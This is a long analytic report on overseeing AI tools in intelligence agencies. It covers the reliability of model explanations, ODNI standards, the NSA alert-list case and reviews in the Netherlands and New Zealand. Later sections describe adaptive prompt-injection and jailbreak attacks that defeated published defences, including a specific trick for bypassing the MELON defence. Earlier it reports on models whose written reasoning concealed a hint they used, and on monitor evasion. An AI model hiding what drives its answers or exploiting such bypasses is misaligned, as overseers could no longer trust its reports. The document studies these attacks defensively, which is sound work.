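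*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning included its use of the hint. It did about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

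*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task was so hard that they had to work through it in writing. Stated reasoning therefore probably deserves more trust when a model works out whether a ship could have reached a port in time than when it gives a quick impression of a person. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are only a rough guide to what an agency would buy now.

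An agency can run the same kind of test on its own tool. It could take a set of reports, change only the nationality of the person they describe, and compare the tool's assessments before and after the change. If the conclusion changes and the stated reasoning never mentions nationality, inspectors will know not to rely on that reasoning as evidence of fair treatment.

For most analytic work, accurate citations would be more useful than an explanation of how the model reached its output. Hughes and colleagues report that analysts need a language model to cite its sources correctly so that they can verify its claims. A citation lets the analyst check whether the source supports the claim, though it does not prove that the model used the source. If the source supports the claim, she can defend it without knowing how the model produced it.

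### Explaining without giving away the boundary

Counterfactuals are the most dangerous explanations to release, because they show an evader what change would have removed an alert. The smuggler had to make repeated trips to find the ship detector's boundary. If he learned how much less transmitter silence would have avoided the alert, he would have one point on that boundary at once, and with the formula he would have all of it. Feature credits reveal less in each case, but a foreign service that collected them for dozens of its officers could use them to train a better substitute model.

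This is a good reason not to publish explanations or send them to suspects, but not a good reason to withhold them from an inspector with security clearance, who may find the names of human sources in the same file. The agency needs to protect her copy as carefully as the model itself. Giving her only a vague phrase such as "travel and communications patterns" would keep the model's decision boundary secret, but she could not use it to check anything.

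Court cases are harder, since the driver's lawyer may want to see whatever the judge relies on. One compromise would be to show the judge the exact explanation in a closed hearing and give the lawyer the facts that went into the score, such as the dates of the border crossings and calls. The lawyer could then show that the cousin had the phone that week. He could not challenge the weight the model gave to the calls, so somebody else with access would have to do that for him.

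### What analysts already have to disclose

US analysts already have a duty to explain their conclusions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets standards for all of them in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Congress passed the law behind these standards in 2004, after a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

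Under Directive 203, an analyst has to describe the quality of her sources and methods, keep evidence separate from assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternatives. If her whole argument depends on an assumption, she has to state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. She expresses likelihood in fixed terms, such as "unlikely" for 20% to 45% and "likely" for 55% to 80%. Her confidence in the basis for a judgement is separate from the likelihood, and she must not state both in the same sentence.

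An analyst has to supply evidence and reasoning that a reader can check, but she doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain. The same standard would allow her to use an opaque model whenever she can support its conclusion independently, as when a linguist checks a machine translation against the recording. But if the case against a lorry driver rests on a pattern across thousands of inputs, she may have no independent argument to support the model's score.

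A score is also a poor substitute for the separate judgements of probability and confidence that the directive requires. A classifier trained on thousands of malicious files and one trained on seven courier phones could both return 0.75. Even if 0.75 were the right probability in both cases, an analyst should have much less confidence in the number based on seven phones. Many alerts are weak by the directive's scale. An alert with a 0.9% chance of being real falls just below the lowest band, "almost no chance", which starts at 1%.

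The companion rules on sourcing may not require analysts to disclose the machine's part. ODNI's *ICD 206* requires a citation whenever a judgement, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on a source. An analyst could cite the driver's travel records correctly and never mention that a detector picked him out of 10 million people. That omission would matter because a strange travel pattern is much weaker evidence when software finds it by searching 10 million people than when investigators find it in the first man they check after a tip-off.

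British analysts work under similar standards, including auditability. Hughes and colleagues suggest reducing a tool's technical measurements to its accuracy and past consistency, then combining the two into a single rating of statistical confidence. The rating would help analysts choose their wording. Officials would see an assessment in plain language and could ask for the technical detail.

A single rating is easy to use, but it could hide the reason for doubt. A tool that is consistently wrong about fishing boats might get the same rating as one that makes random errors, although an analyst could correct only the consistent errors. All the officials in the British exercise were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, but only a minority asked how developers had trained and tested the system. A layered report would therefore leave the analyst to do most of the checking of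 how the system was trained and tested.

### Extending the duty to AI

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a US government intelligence analyst during a fellowship at Harvard, examines what two of the directive's standards would require of a language model. In one example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A model that reports only that he drove "evasively" has replaced the evidence with an interpretation. It should give the details first, then say that they may indicate an attempt to avoid surveillance, and cite a source that describes such behaviour.

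If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the model should revise its conclusion. It should also offer a plausible alternative explanation and say why it is less persuasive. An analyst can check whether the output meets these requirements, but a model could meet them all by presenting reasoning that it did not use to reach its conclusion.

McMahon also wants tools to follow four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A system should give reasons for its output, make them understandable to the user, make sure they correctly reflect how it produced the output, and operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. The hint experiment shows that the third principle is the hardest for language models to meet. The confidence requirement helps only if the system's confidence is justified, which it was not in the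 Air Force's target-recognition program.

His proposed amendment to Directive 203 would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He limits it to assessments and excludes data that machine learning has already processed, because an analyst may not know when or how that happened. This makes the rule practical for drafts, but it does not cover the detector that selected the lorry driver, where the analyst most needs to know what the machine did.

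ODNI has since filled part of that gap through other rules. Federal News Network reported that a sourcing standard from December 2024 covers how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting, classification models and generative AI. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide for practitioners, says the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the citation must give enough detail for a reader to judge the tool's reliability. This detail matters because the same model can produce different results with a different prompt or setting. However, the standard is about public and commercial information, which did not include SKYNET's phone records.

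ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive signed that January, requires agencies to design AI, where relevant, so that staff can meet the existing standards on analysis and sourcing. It also requires that data be traceable from input to output as far as is practicable, and that staff be able to challenge and reject what the AI recommends. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. That exception is understandable, but it is likely to cover tools for detecting spies more often than translation tools.

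The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece from May 2026, argues that the AI directive is not enough. It calls for the analytic standards to cover the data that goes into a model, the prompts that analysts use and the reasons for choosing one model over another, and for developers to build those standards into the tools. Automatically recording prompts would be a clear improvement, because few analysts will remember months later exactly what they typed. A stated reason for choosing a model is less useful unless the agency has tested the alternatives.

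### Records or explanations

An inspector with limited time may learn more from good records than from explanations of single alerts. If she reads the feature credits for 50 of the detector's 10,090 alerts, she will learn why those 50 people scored highly, but not how many alerts were false, whether the agency lowered the threshold last spring, or whether anyone read the files. She could find the first two in test results and a history of changes. The access log might also show that the analyst had the driver's file open for 40 seconds before approving surveillance, an important fact that no explanation of the model could reveal.

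The US intelligence agencies' 2020 ethics framework called on AI users to document a tool's intended use, design, limitations, data and changes over time, according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020). When a reporter asked how ODNI would verify compliance, an official pointed to this documentation, which inspectors general, lawyers and privacy officers could read. *50 USC 3334m* calls for policies on how to audit models, what documents an auditor should receive and what records should accompany tools bought from outside suppliers. The ODNI directive on AI requires each agency to audit its AI periodically and enter its models in a central registry.

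Records have weaknesses too, because the agency under inspection writes them, and a log can show that the driver's file was open without showing that anyone was thinking about it. A detector with excellent average test results may also have wrongly flagged this driver because of his cousin's calls. If he complains, the inspector has to examine his case, and she needs to know what produced his score to do so. Test results may also fail to reveal that a model relies on religion or a proxy for it, while feature credits might raise that suspicion.

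Agencies should give priority to records because they help answer all four of the inspector's questions, while an explanation mainly helps with one. They should still keep enough information to explain any single alert later. For a detector, that means the person's data as it stood on the day of the alert, the model version and the threshold. For a language model, it means the documents it processed, the full prompt, the settings and the output itself, since the same prompt may produce different text next time.

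With those records, an inspector can correct the call data, run the old model again and see whether the driver's alert disappears. She can also try several explanation methods instead of accepting the one the agency chose. She can do neither if the agency rents its model from a company that later withdraws it, so the agency's contract would have to guarantee access to old versions.

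## What oversight bodies have been able to check

An inspector can rerun an old alert only if the agency has kept the right records and lets her see them. Few public documents show an outsider attempting this. The most detailed is a 2009 US court document about software much simpler than AI.

### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to rule on US intelligence collection, allowed the NSA to collect telephone companies' call records in bulk. Nearly all the records concerned people nobody was investigating, so the court let the NSA search them only for phone numbers that the agency had specific reasons to link to a terrorist target. This test is known as reasonable articulable suspicion.

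The NSA already had an alert list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with newly arrived call records and notified analysts of any match. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had passed the test for approval by 15 January 2009. The software checked the other 15,900, or 89% of the list, against the records anyway. The NSA allowed further analysis only of approved numbers, but the government conceded that the daily comparison itself broke the court's rules.

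The court did not know this for more than two and a half years because it relied on the government's reports. The first report, in August 2006, said that all 3,980 numbers on a list had gone through the required checks. An NSA lawyer had sent colleagues a draft and asked them to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected this claim, and the NSA repeated it in every report until December 2008.

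The NSA explained that the people who reviewed the first report had understood its terms differently. It also admitted that there had been "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. Some staff had believed that the restrictions covered only records already in the archive. The judge, Reggie Walton, wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". He demanded explanations from officials including the FBI director and the NSA's inspector general, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a legal archive at the University of Michigan.

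The alert list was only used to check whether two phone numbers were the same. An AI detector is much harder to describe accurately because its results also depend on training data, a threshold and regular updates. But an outsider with direct access to the alert list could have found the problem without technical knowledge. If about 89% of the numbers were unapproved throughout, someone who asked to see the approvals for three randomly chosen numbers would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one violation.

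Other violations would have been harder to spot. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the call records for 2,373 foreign numbers that had not passed the test, unaware that their tool was searching these restricted records. The NSA gave them more training and changed the tool so that analysts had to turn on access deliberately. One analyst did not install the new version and searched for five more unapproved numbers. Two others searched for 280, apparently with the new version installed.

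In February 2009, during a full technical review ordered by its director, the NSA discovered that a second automated tool had been searching for unapproved numbers since 2006. In a separate matter before the court, a filter meant to prevent excessive collection had not worked for about six months. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with confidence whether it was following the rules.

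The judge let the agency continue collecting records but barred analysts from searching them for intelligence without the court's approval in each case, unless a life was in immediate danger. Before he would consider restoring normal access, officials had to swear that they had tested every technical fix and shown that it worked.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could not establish whether the programme was worth the intrusion. The government cited 275 reports to the FBI identifying 2,549 phone numbers, and gave three examples of preliminary investigations that followed. Judge Walton did not consider the opening of a preliminary investigation particularly significant. His order does not give the number of matches or how many led to a terrorist, so nobody can calculate the alert list's precision from it.

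The NSA accepted in its own account that it had run the alert process in an unauthorised way and had described it inaccurately in every report. The violations continued after its technical review. Homan and Kincaid (2014), who summarised the case for the Michigan archive, write that the NSA told the court about several more instances of mishandled data in September 2009.

### New Zealand's favourable review

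New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, has examined AI itself and reached a more reassuring conclusion. His classified report covers the AI systems at the country's Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) and its signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), and how the agencies assess, approve and deploy them. The public can read only a three-page summary dated June 2026, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), which omits technical capabilities and operations.

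Horsley judged the two agencies' approach to AI cautious. He found that neither had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as triaging large or disorganised collections of data before people analysed them.

This is less reassuring if triage doesn't count as a decision, since triage can also determine which documents nobody reads. Horsley also said only that it was his "impression" that both agencies understood the need for a person to verify the output, and an agency that understands this can still miss most of the errors. His public summary has no figures on how often the tools were wrong or analysts corrected them.

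Horsley's criticisms mostly concern documentation. Guidance on AI was scattered across the New Zealand agencies' document systems, and some documents did not explain the risks well enough. He wants each tool to have one authoritative, up-to-date source of information that is easy to find. The NSA's experience suggests that accurate documentation matters to oversight, since a wrong description of the alert list misled a court for years. The New Zealand agencies told Horsley that they were fixing some of the gaps. They have also set up an expert group to develop a framework for AI risks and a central register of the systems in use.

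New Zealand's intelligence law has no specific rules on AI for Horsley to enforce. Under the Intelligence and Security Act 2017, an agency needs a warrant if it uses AI to help with something otherwise unlawful, such as covert surveillance in a private place, but the warrant authorises the intrusion rather than the use of AI. An agency needs no authorisation to test a tool on dummy data.

The agencies have not signed the government's Algorithm Charter, which commits public bodies to be open about their algorithms and to let people challenge decisions that rely on them. Horsley accepts that the charter does not suit covert work, and he found that the agencies' policies reasonably match its principles as far as practicable.

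### What Dutch inspectors found in the systems

In the Netherlands, the review committee for the intelligence services, CTIVD, published far more about what it found. Its report number 84, *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), examines how the civilian and military services handle bulk datasets. These are large collections, sometimes with millions of entries, mostly about people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will investigate.

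CTIVD did its own research in the services' systems, read internal documents and questioned staff. It also sampled datasets, focusing on the riskier ones, and examined how the services had handled them at different stages. The report has no secret version or annex and includes every unlawful or careless practice CTIVD found.

Some departments used bulk datasets to support the services' work rather than to produce intelligence directly. CTIVD gives improving models or software as an example of such support. The departments did not apply the usual limits on how much data they could keep, for how long, and who could see it. CTIVD found this unlawful because the law allows no exemption for support work.

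*The intelligence services want more power*, by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, presents this as a finding that the services may not train computer models on bulk data. It adds that they appear to be using the models to develop AI that can collect and analyse even more data. CTIVD's own finding was narrower. It objected to the missing safeguards and suggested that a revised law could permit support uses if they proved necessary. It did not identify the models, and it considered the existing practice of limiting access to a few employees a reasonable protection.

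CTIVD found no sign of improper algorithms in the cases it studied. But in those cases staff looked up specific details, such as who used a particular phone number, so the finding is weak evidence about software that searches a whole dataset for suspicious patterns.

Anyone trying to reconstruct a decision would have the most trouble with the access logs. They show who searched which data, but often cannot show whether that person had permission at the time, because access rules changed and employees moved between departments. They also do not distinguish between retrieving a record in a search and using it further. CTIVD learned of several cases in which employees had unauthorised access to restricted datasets. The services had discovered most of these cases and reported them to CTIVD.

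Checking more log entries would not solve this problem. If one search in 1,000 were unauthorised, an inspector would have to check about 3,000 searches for a 95% chance of including at least one unauthorised search, and she might still not recognise it from these logs.

CTIVD also recommended better data lineage, a record of where a piece of data came from, what the service did with it and where it ended up. Lineage could show which facts in a finished assessment rest on bulk data. It would also help the services, which can keep certain datasets only if they show that the data is still necessary.

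In the government's response, AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the interior and defence ministers agreed that support uses lacked a legal basis and said they would address this when they revise the intelligence law. They argued that the datasets contain mostly technical information and that existing policy permits support uses only when the intrusion is slight. They promised better logs, but said the level of detail would depend on what is technically feasible. They also promised a study of data lineage, but said any improvement would have to be worth the storage space.

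The ministers rejected one recommendation, which was to create a way of deciding when the services should assess several datasets together. A list that links phone numbers to names reveals little about the people on it, but combined with a record of phone locations it shows where they go. AI makes it easier to link datasets in this way. The ministers feared that the recommendation would force the services to assess all their datasets together and put even harmless ones under strict controls.

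CTIVD had asked only for criteria to decide which datasets needed a joint assessment. Assessing every combination would be impractical, because 20 datasets have more than a million possible combinations, but the services could start with the datasets their analysts search together.

### Reviews without published findings

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has not yet published findings from its study of AI in the security agencies. The study, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025, number 25-13), was still in progress in July 2026.

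In October 2025, the office of Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner was still gathering information about how the authorities it oversees use AI. It described the basis for collecting this information, its AI "Scope of Interest", when overseers from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand met in London that month, according to FIORC's summary, *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*. GCHQ may be right that the commissioner can audit its privacy assessments, but an auditor who examines individual assessments can still lack an overview of the AI tools in use.

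At the meeting, the commissioner's panel of technology experts, chaired by the computer scientist Muffy Calder, led discussions on the risks of language models and on how to judge proportionality while a system is under development. Proportionality is hard to judge then because an agency may be training a model on thousands of people's data before anyone knows whether it will work.

Australia's inspector-general described an inquiry into agencies' use of AI, and the New Zealand and Canadian overseers outlined their own work. The FIORC summary gives no findings about any agency. The members agreed to keep sharing good practice on AI oversight and to meet again in Wellington in December 2026. Sharing good practice could spare a small office from inventing its own methods, but each member still has to inspect its own country's agencies.

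### Systems, suppliers and staff

CTIVD could learn a lot by working inside the Dutch services' systems, but agencies increasingly use data and software held outside their own systems. Privacy International cites a 2021 Financial Times report that the British government had hired Amazon Web Services to host data for its intelligence agencies. Other companies sell access to platforms that combine data from many sources, so an agency can search the data without holding a copy. An oversight body allowed to inspect only the agency's own computers would miss part of the process.

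*Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, asked oversight practitioners from eleven democracies about data that intelligence agencies buy, such as phone locations that apps collect for advertisers. All but one of the national delegations said nobody informs them when an agency signs a new contract. None could delay or block a contract. Most said they could not publicly report how much of this data the agencies can access.

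The survey covered purchased data rather than AI, but such data can be used to train AI models. Interface quotes an official review of Britain's surveillance law, which found that the best training data is often public and sometimes commercially curated. An overseer who never hears about a contract cannot ask which data trained a tool or whether the supplier keeps old versions. Interface wants governments to give overseers access to all data storage locations and the power to demand information from companies. It also wants agencies to keep an inventory of every database they can search, including those on a supplier's servers.

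New powers alone would not be enough. Most of the oversight bodies in the survey could already audit how agencies share data with partners, but no delegation reported an audit of transfers involving purchased data. Some may lack the staff, and others may have considered different checks more urgent.

Poor records can waste much of an inspector's time, as the Dutch logs show. An inspector who checked 20 searches a day would need 150 working days to check 3,000 searches from just one tool. If the log recorded the user's permission next to every search, a simple program could check all of them overnight. An oversight body with only two technical specialists may therefore gain more from insisting on good logs than from hiring a third. Interface suggests that overseers could also use AI to review contracts, as long as it does not create new risks. A person would still have to read the important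 contracts, because the software might miss a key clause.

In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, which left it without a quorum. The board still released a staff report that year on the FBI's use of publicly and commercially available information. According to Interface, the staff confirmed that the FBI does not buy continuous real-time location data. They also described several commercial tools that the FBI uses, but did not include information on some others, such as Clearview AI's face recognition tool. Without a quorum, the board cannot adopt recommendations based on the staff's findings.

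### What has to stay secret

The agencies' strongest argument for secrecy is still the risk of evasion. Horsley has a legal duty not to reveal anything that would compromise the agencies' methods, and he accepts that covert work limits how far the agencies can explain their AI to the public. Privacy International complains that agencies are sometimes eager to advertise their use of AI but careful not to reveal what they do with it. Interface warns that discriminatory or unlawful practices may go unnoticed and therefore unchallenged.

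Much of this conflict disappears if one considers each kind of information separately. Publishing a detector's threshold would help people evade it, but publishing the number of times an agency broke its own rules would not. Walton's order was top secret when he signed it, and parts of the public version are still blacked out. Even so, the public can learn from it that 15,900 numbers lacked approval, and the order does not identify any of them. CTIVD described some working methods only in general terms but could still publish all the breaches it found.

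Error rates are harder to disclose safely. Disclosing that an agency's detector misses half of all foreign agents would help foreign intelligence services decide how many to send. But overseers with security clearance could see the figure and tell the public whether the agency had measured its error rates and whether the results met a standard it had set in advance.

Disclosure also lets people outside government act. After CTIVD publicly reported in 2020 that the Dutch services had kept data on millions of people for too long, Bits of Freedom filed a complaint and won, and the services had to delete the data. Bits of Freedom now wants oversight to be binding, so that fixing problems depends less on the agencies' cooperation. CTIVD can already order the services to destroy some bulk datasets if it finds that a minister extended their use unlawfully, but the ministers were free to reject its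 recommendation on assessing datasets together.

Agencies have a much weaker case for withholding information from cleared overseers than from the public. These overseers may be the only independent people able to check a system inside what Deeks calls the "double black box" of opaque AI and government secrecy. A simplified description of the system could mislead them as badly as the NSA's misled the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

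### Records for reconstructing one judgement

To reconstruct the case of the lorry driver under surveillance, an inspector would need other records besides those that let her rerun his alert. The New Zealand, Dutch and American reviews point to several.

| Record | What the inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Legal authority for each dataset, including the training data | Whether the agency could lawfully use the driver's records and train the detector on other people's |
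| A current map of every automated process that uses the data | Whether software searched his records before anyone checked the rules |
| The analyst's permissions and the access rules in force that day | Whether she was entitled to open his file |
| The path from the original data to each claim about him | Which parts of the case for surveillance rest on the alert |
| What the agency told the judge or minister about the detector | Whether the person who approved the surveillance had an accurate description |
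| What the surveillance found | Whether the alert was right |

Someone who knows the software should compare the official description with what the software does, and sign the comparison. At the NSA, people familiar with the alert list received the lawyer's draft, but none of them corrected it. A signature would at least make one person responsible for the comparison. The agency should repeat the comparison whenever the software changes.

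Privacy rules can make later reconstruction impossible. The Dutch services must destroy bulk datasets obtained through special powers, such as hacking, after 18 months unless a minister extends the period. An inspector who arrives after two years may find that the travel records of millions of people have been deleted, which usually benefits those people. If the law lets the agency keep the driver's records in his case file, she can still recalculate his score, but she cannot repeat the search to see how many other people it would have flagged. The agency should therefore record that number on the day of the search.

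Overseers can check whether an agency's records are complete before anyone complains. An inspector could choose a sentence from a finished assessment and ask the agency to trace it back to the original data, or choose an alert at random and trace what the agency did about it. If the agency can do this only by asking the engineer who built the tool, the records are inadequate, but the engineer can still help complete them.

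## Continuous validation and red-teaming

Good records let an inspector reconstruct a single alert, but the agency has to test a system to learn how many threats it misses and how easily someone could fool it. Validation means checking that the system does its job on the data it receives in use. In red-teaming, people or software play the adversary and try to make the system fail. Both have to continue for as long as the system is in use, because the data, the adversaries and the system itself keep changing.

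### Before the first live alert

The first test should use data newer than anything the model learned from, since malware detectors that did well on shuffled files did much worse on later ones. A short gap between training and test data proves little. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) used training files from January 2022 and test files from April 2022, and cautions that date order is "not a substitute" for a longer observation window. *More Is Never Less* (2026) comes closer to real use by testing malware detectors over 30 successive months, retraining them every month, both with and without an attacker.

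It also keeps separate counts of malware that the detector would have missed anyway and malware that it flagged until the attacker altered the file. An agency needs both figures. Suppose a detector flags only five of 100 malicious files and an attacker disguises one of the five. The attack success rate is 20%, which may look tolerable, but 96 of the 100 files get through.

The next step is to trial the detector alongside existing practice. For several months it examines live records, and a separate team investigates its alerts without telling the analysts who follow up ordinary leads. Suppose the analysts find 20 threats and the detector finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The detector found 12 of the analysts' 20 threats, a recall of 60%. If the two methods work independently, its 30 finds are also about 60% of all the threats, so there are about 50 in total. The two lists contain 38 different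 threats, so both methods missed about 12.

The two methods are unlikely to be independent, because a careless smuggler is easier to catch by either one. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the agency should assume that more than 12 threats escaped.

### Planted cases and the rule of three

Once the detector is in use, testers can plant invented cases among the real records, such as a ship that behaves like a known smuggler. If the software flags the case and the analyst keeps the alert, both have passed. The testers have to step in before anyone sends a patrol, and remove the invented records before the model next retrains.

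Suppose the system catches all 60 planted cases. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *m*)^60, which is 4.6% when *m* is 5%. The agency can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate for cases of this kind is below 5%. The rule of three, a shortcut for this calculation, puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, which is also 5% here. One miss in the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%, and getting it below 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss.

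*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of whether language models give harmful answers. If one prompt in 1,000 produced a harmful answer, a test of 313 prompts would produce none 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take almost 3,000 prompts.

The calculation assumes that the planted cases are independent. If testers make 12 slightly altered copies of each of five smuggling trips, the detector may treat all 12 copies of a trip alike, which makes the test closer to five trials than to 60. Five trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 45%.

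A detector can also pass by flagging too much. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who calibrate a system to pass a test of this kind. They could lower the threshold until the system flagged every planted case. The limit on misses would still hold, but analysts would face more false alarms, so testers should always report the number of false alerts at the same threshold.

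Even a well-designed set of 60 planted cases cannot show whether the detector would catch methods that nobody thought to include. If half of all smugglers now exchange cargo inside a crowded harbour that the detector does not monitor, the detector can catch every planted case and still miss half of the real ones.

### What a random audit can find

Random audits cover unknown methods too, because inspectors choose records without deciding beforehand what a threat looks like. But they seldom find rare threats. In the running example, an audit of 10,000 of the 9.99 million records without alerts has about a 1% chance of finding any of the 10 missed threats.

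For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to read about 2.6 million records. At an hour each, that would take about 1,500 analysts a full year.

An oversight body learns almost nothing about how many threats the detector misses if it hears only that the agency audited 10,000 records and found no threats. By the rule of three, that result means a rate below three in 10,000, which still allows for about 3,000 missed threats among the 9.99 million records. Since the detector caught 90, its recall could be as low as 3%.

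### Watching the inputs and the alerts

Between tests, software can monitor the detector's inputs and how many alerts it produces. Suppose the 10,090 alerts in the running example came in one month. Chance would typically move that number by about 100 either way, so a jump of 500 deserves investigation. The cause could be a congested port, a broken sensor or a supplier that has changed its data format. Counting the inputs from each source helps distinguish these causes.

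If all 90 people behind the real alerts learned to evade the detector, the total number of alerts would fall by less than its normal monthly variation. Alert counts are therefore nearly useless for noticing that rare threats have disappeared from the list, though they are good for noticing faults and large changes in harmless behaviour.

Because a language model that writes summaries raises no alerts to count, an agency can monitor it by giving it the same few hundred stored documents every night, with the same prompt and settings, and measuring how much the summaries change. A sudden shift beyond the usual variation may mean the supplier has altered the model.

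### Why a fixed test set overstates safety

A red team should look for the methods that the planted cases leave out. It will find few of them if it only replays attacks that worked in the past, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences for language models. These defences were designed to stop either jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful answers, or prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material such as a foreign website could mislead a tool summarising it.

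The original tests of these defences mostly used fixed lists of attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries pieces of text on the defended model, scores the results and writes new attempts based on the most promising ones. In one version, a language model wrote the new attempts and another model graded them from 1 to 10. In another, the group retrained the attacking model on its scores. The group also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, which drew more than 500 people.

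| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Puts a separate filter around the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
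| Relies on a check the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, for example, succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting. Fixed attacks are a weak test partly because developers often use known attacks to build their defences.

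Attacks on MELON, a defence against hidden instructions, succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the action as caused by hidden instructions. Attacks written without knowledge of this succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker given a description of MELON added a line telling the model to ignore the hidden instructions if it was only writing a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

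These rates come from attackers with ample computing power, many attempts and useful feedback. For instance, the automated attacker could see the confidence score of each filter it attacked. A foreign service that plants text on a website never sees the agency's summary, so it would probably succeed less often unless it could practice on a close copy of the agency's system. The figures give reason to doubt the original tests, but they do not predict how often a real attack would work.

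Automated attacks missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

### Later tests with adaptive attackers

Later studies also show that fixed tests overstate how well defences work, though by varying amounts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

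Some defences hold up better. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks on a defence called DRIFT raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini only from 2.6% to 6.4%. Two others, CaMeL and ROPE, track how information flows through the system, so if developers have set the rules correctly, an attacker cannot defeat them just by rewording the hidden instruction. Defences that blocked attacks often made the model less useful, so testers also have to measure how well it does ordinary tasks.

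*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only set-up that leaked nothing, across 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it. An agency could use such a check to stop a tool from revealing a code name. The check would not help if an adversary planted an instruction to leave out a shipping firm's new vessels, because the program could not detect the omission without a record of the vessels.

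An attack may fail only because the red team was too weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested an automated attacker on several defended models, but in most cases the attacker's score stayed at zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A red team can check for this problem by first trying its method on an undefended copy of the model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended version is little evidence that the defense works.

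Training malware detectors on known attacks has similar limits. *REPLICANT* hardened detectors against a restricted set of changes to malicious files, then gradually allowed the attacker more kinds of changes. The detectors became easier to evade as the range of allowed changes grew.

Repeated attacks can succeed even when each attempt has a low chance of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 200 attempts at the 0.5% rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a foreign intelligence service can publish 200 malicious web pages cheaply.

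### Who should play the adversary

An agency can use its own staff, the tool's supplier or an independent group. Each sees a different part of the system.

| Red team | Access | Incentives | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | The agency's prompts, documents and past evasions, but often not the inside of a bought model | May hesitate to embarrass managers who chose the tool | Few new people learn the agency's methods |
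| Supplier | The model and its training, but usually not the agency's files | Wants to fix faults, and also to keep the contract | Has to learn how the agency uses the tool |
| Independent | Whatever the agency and supplier agree to show | Gains a reputation, a fee or a prize by finding faults | Needs clearance or an unclassified copy |

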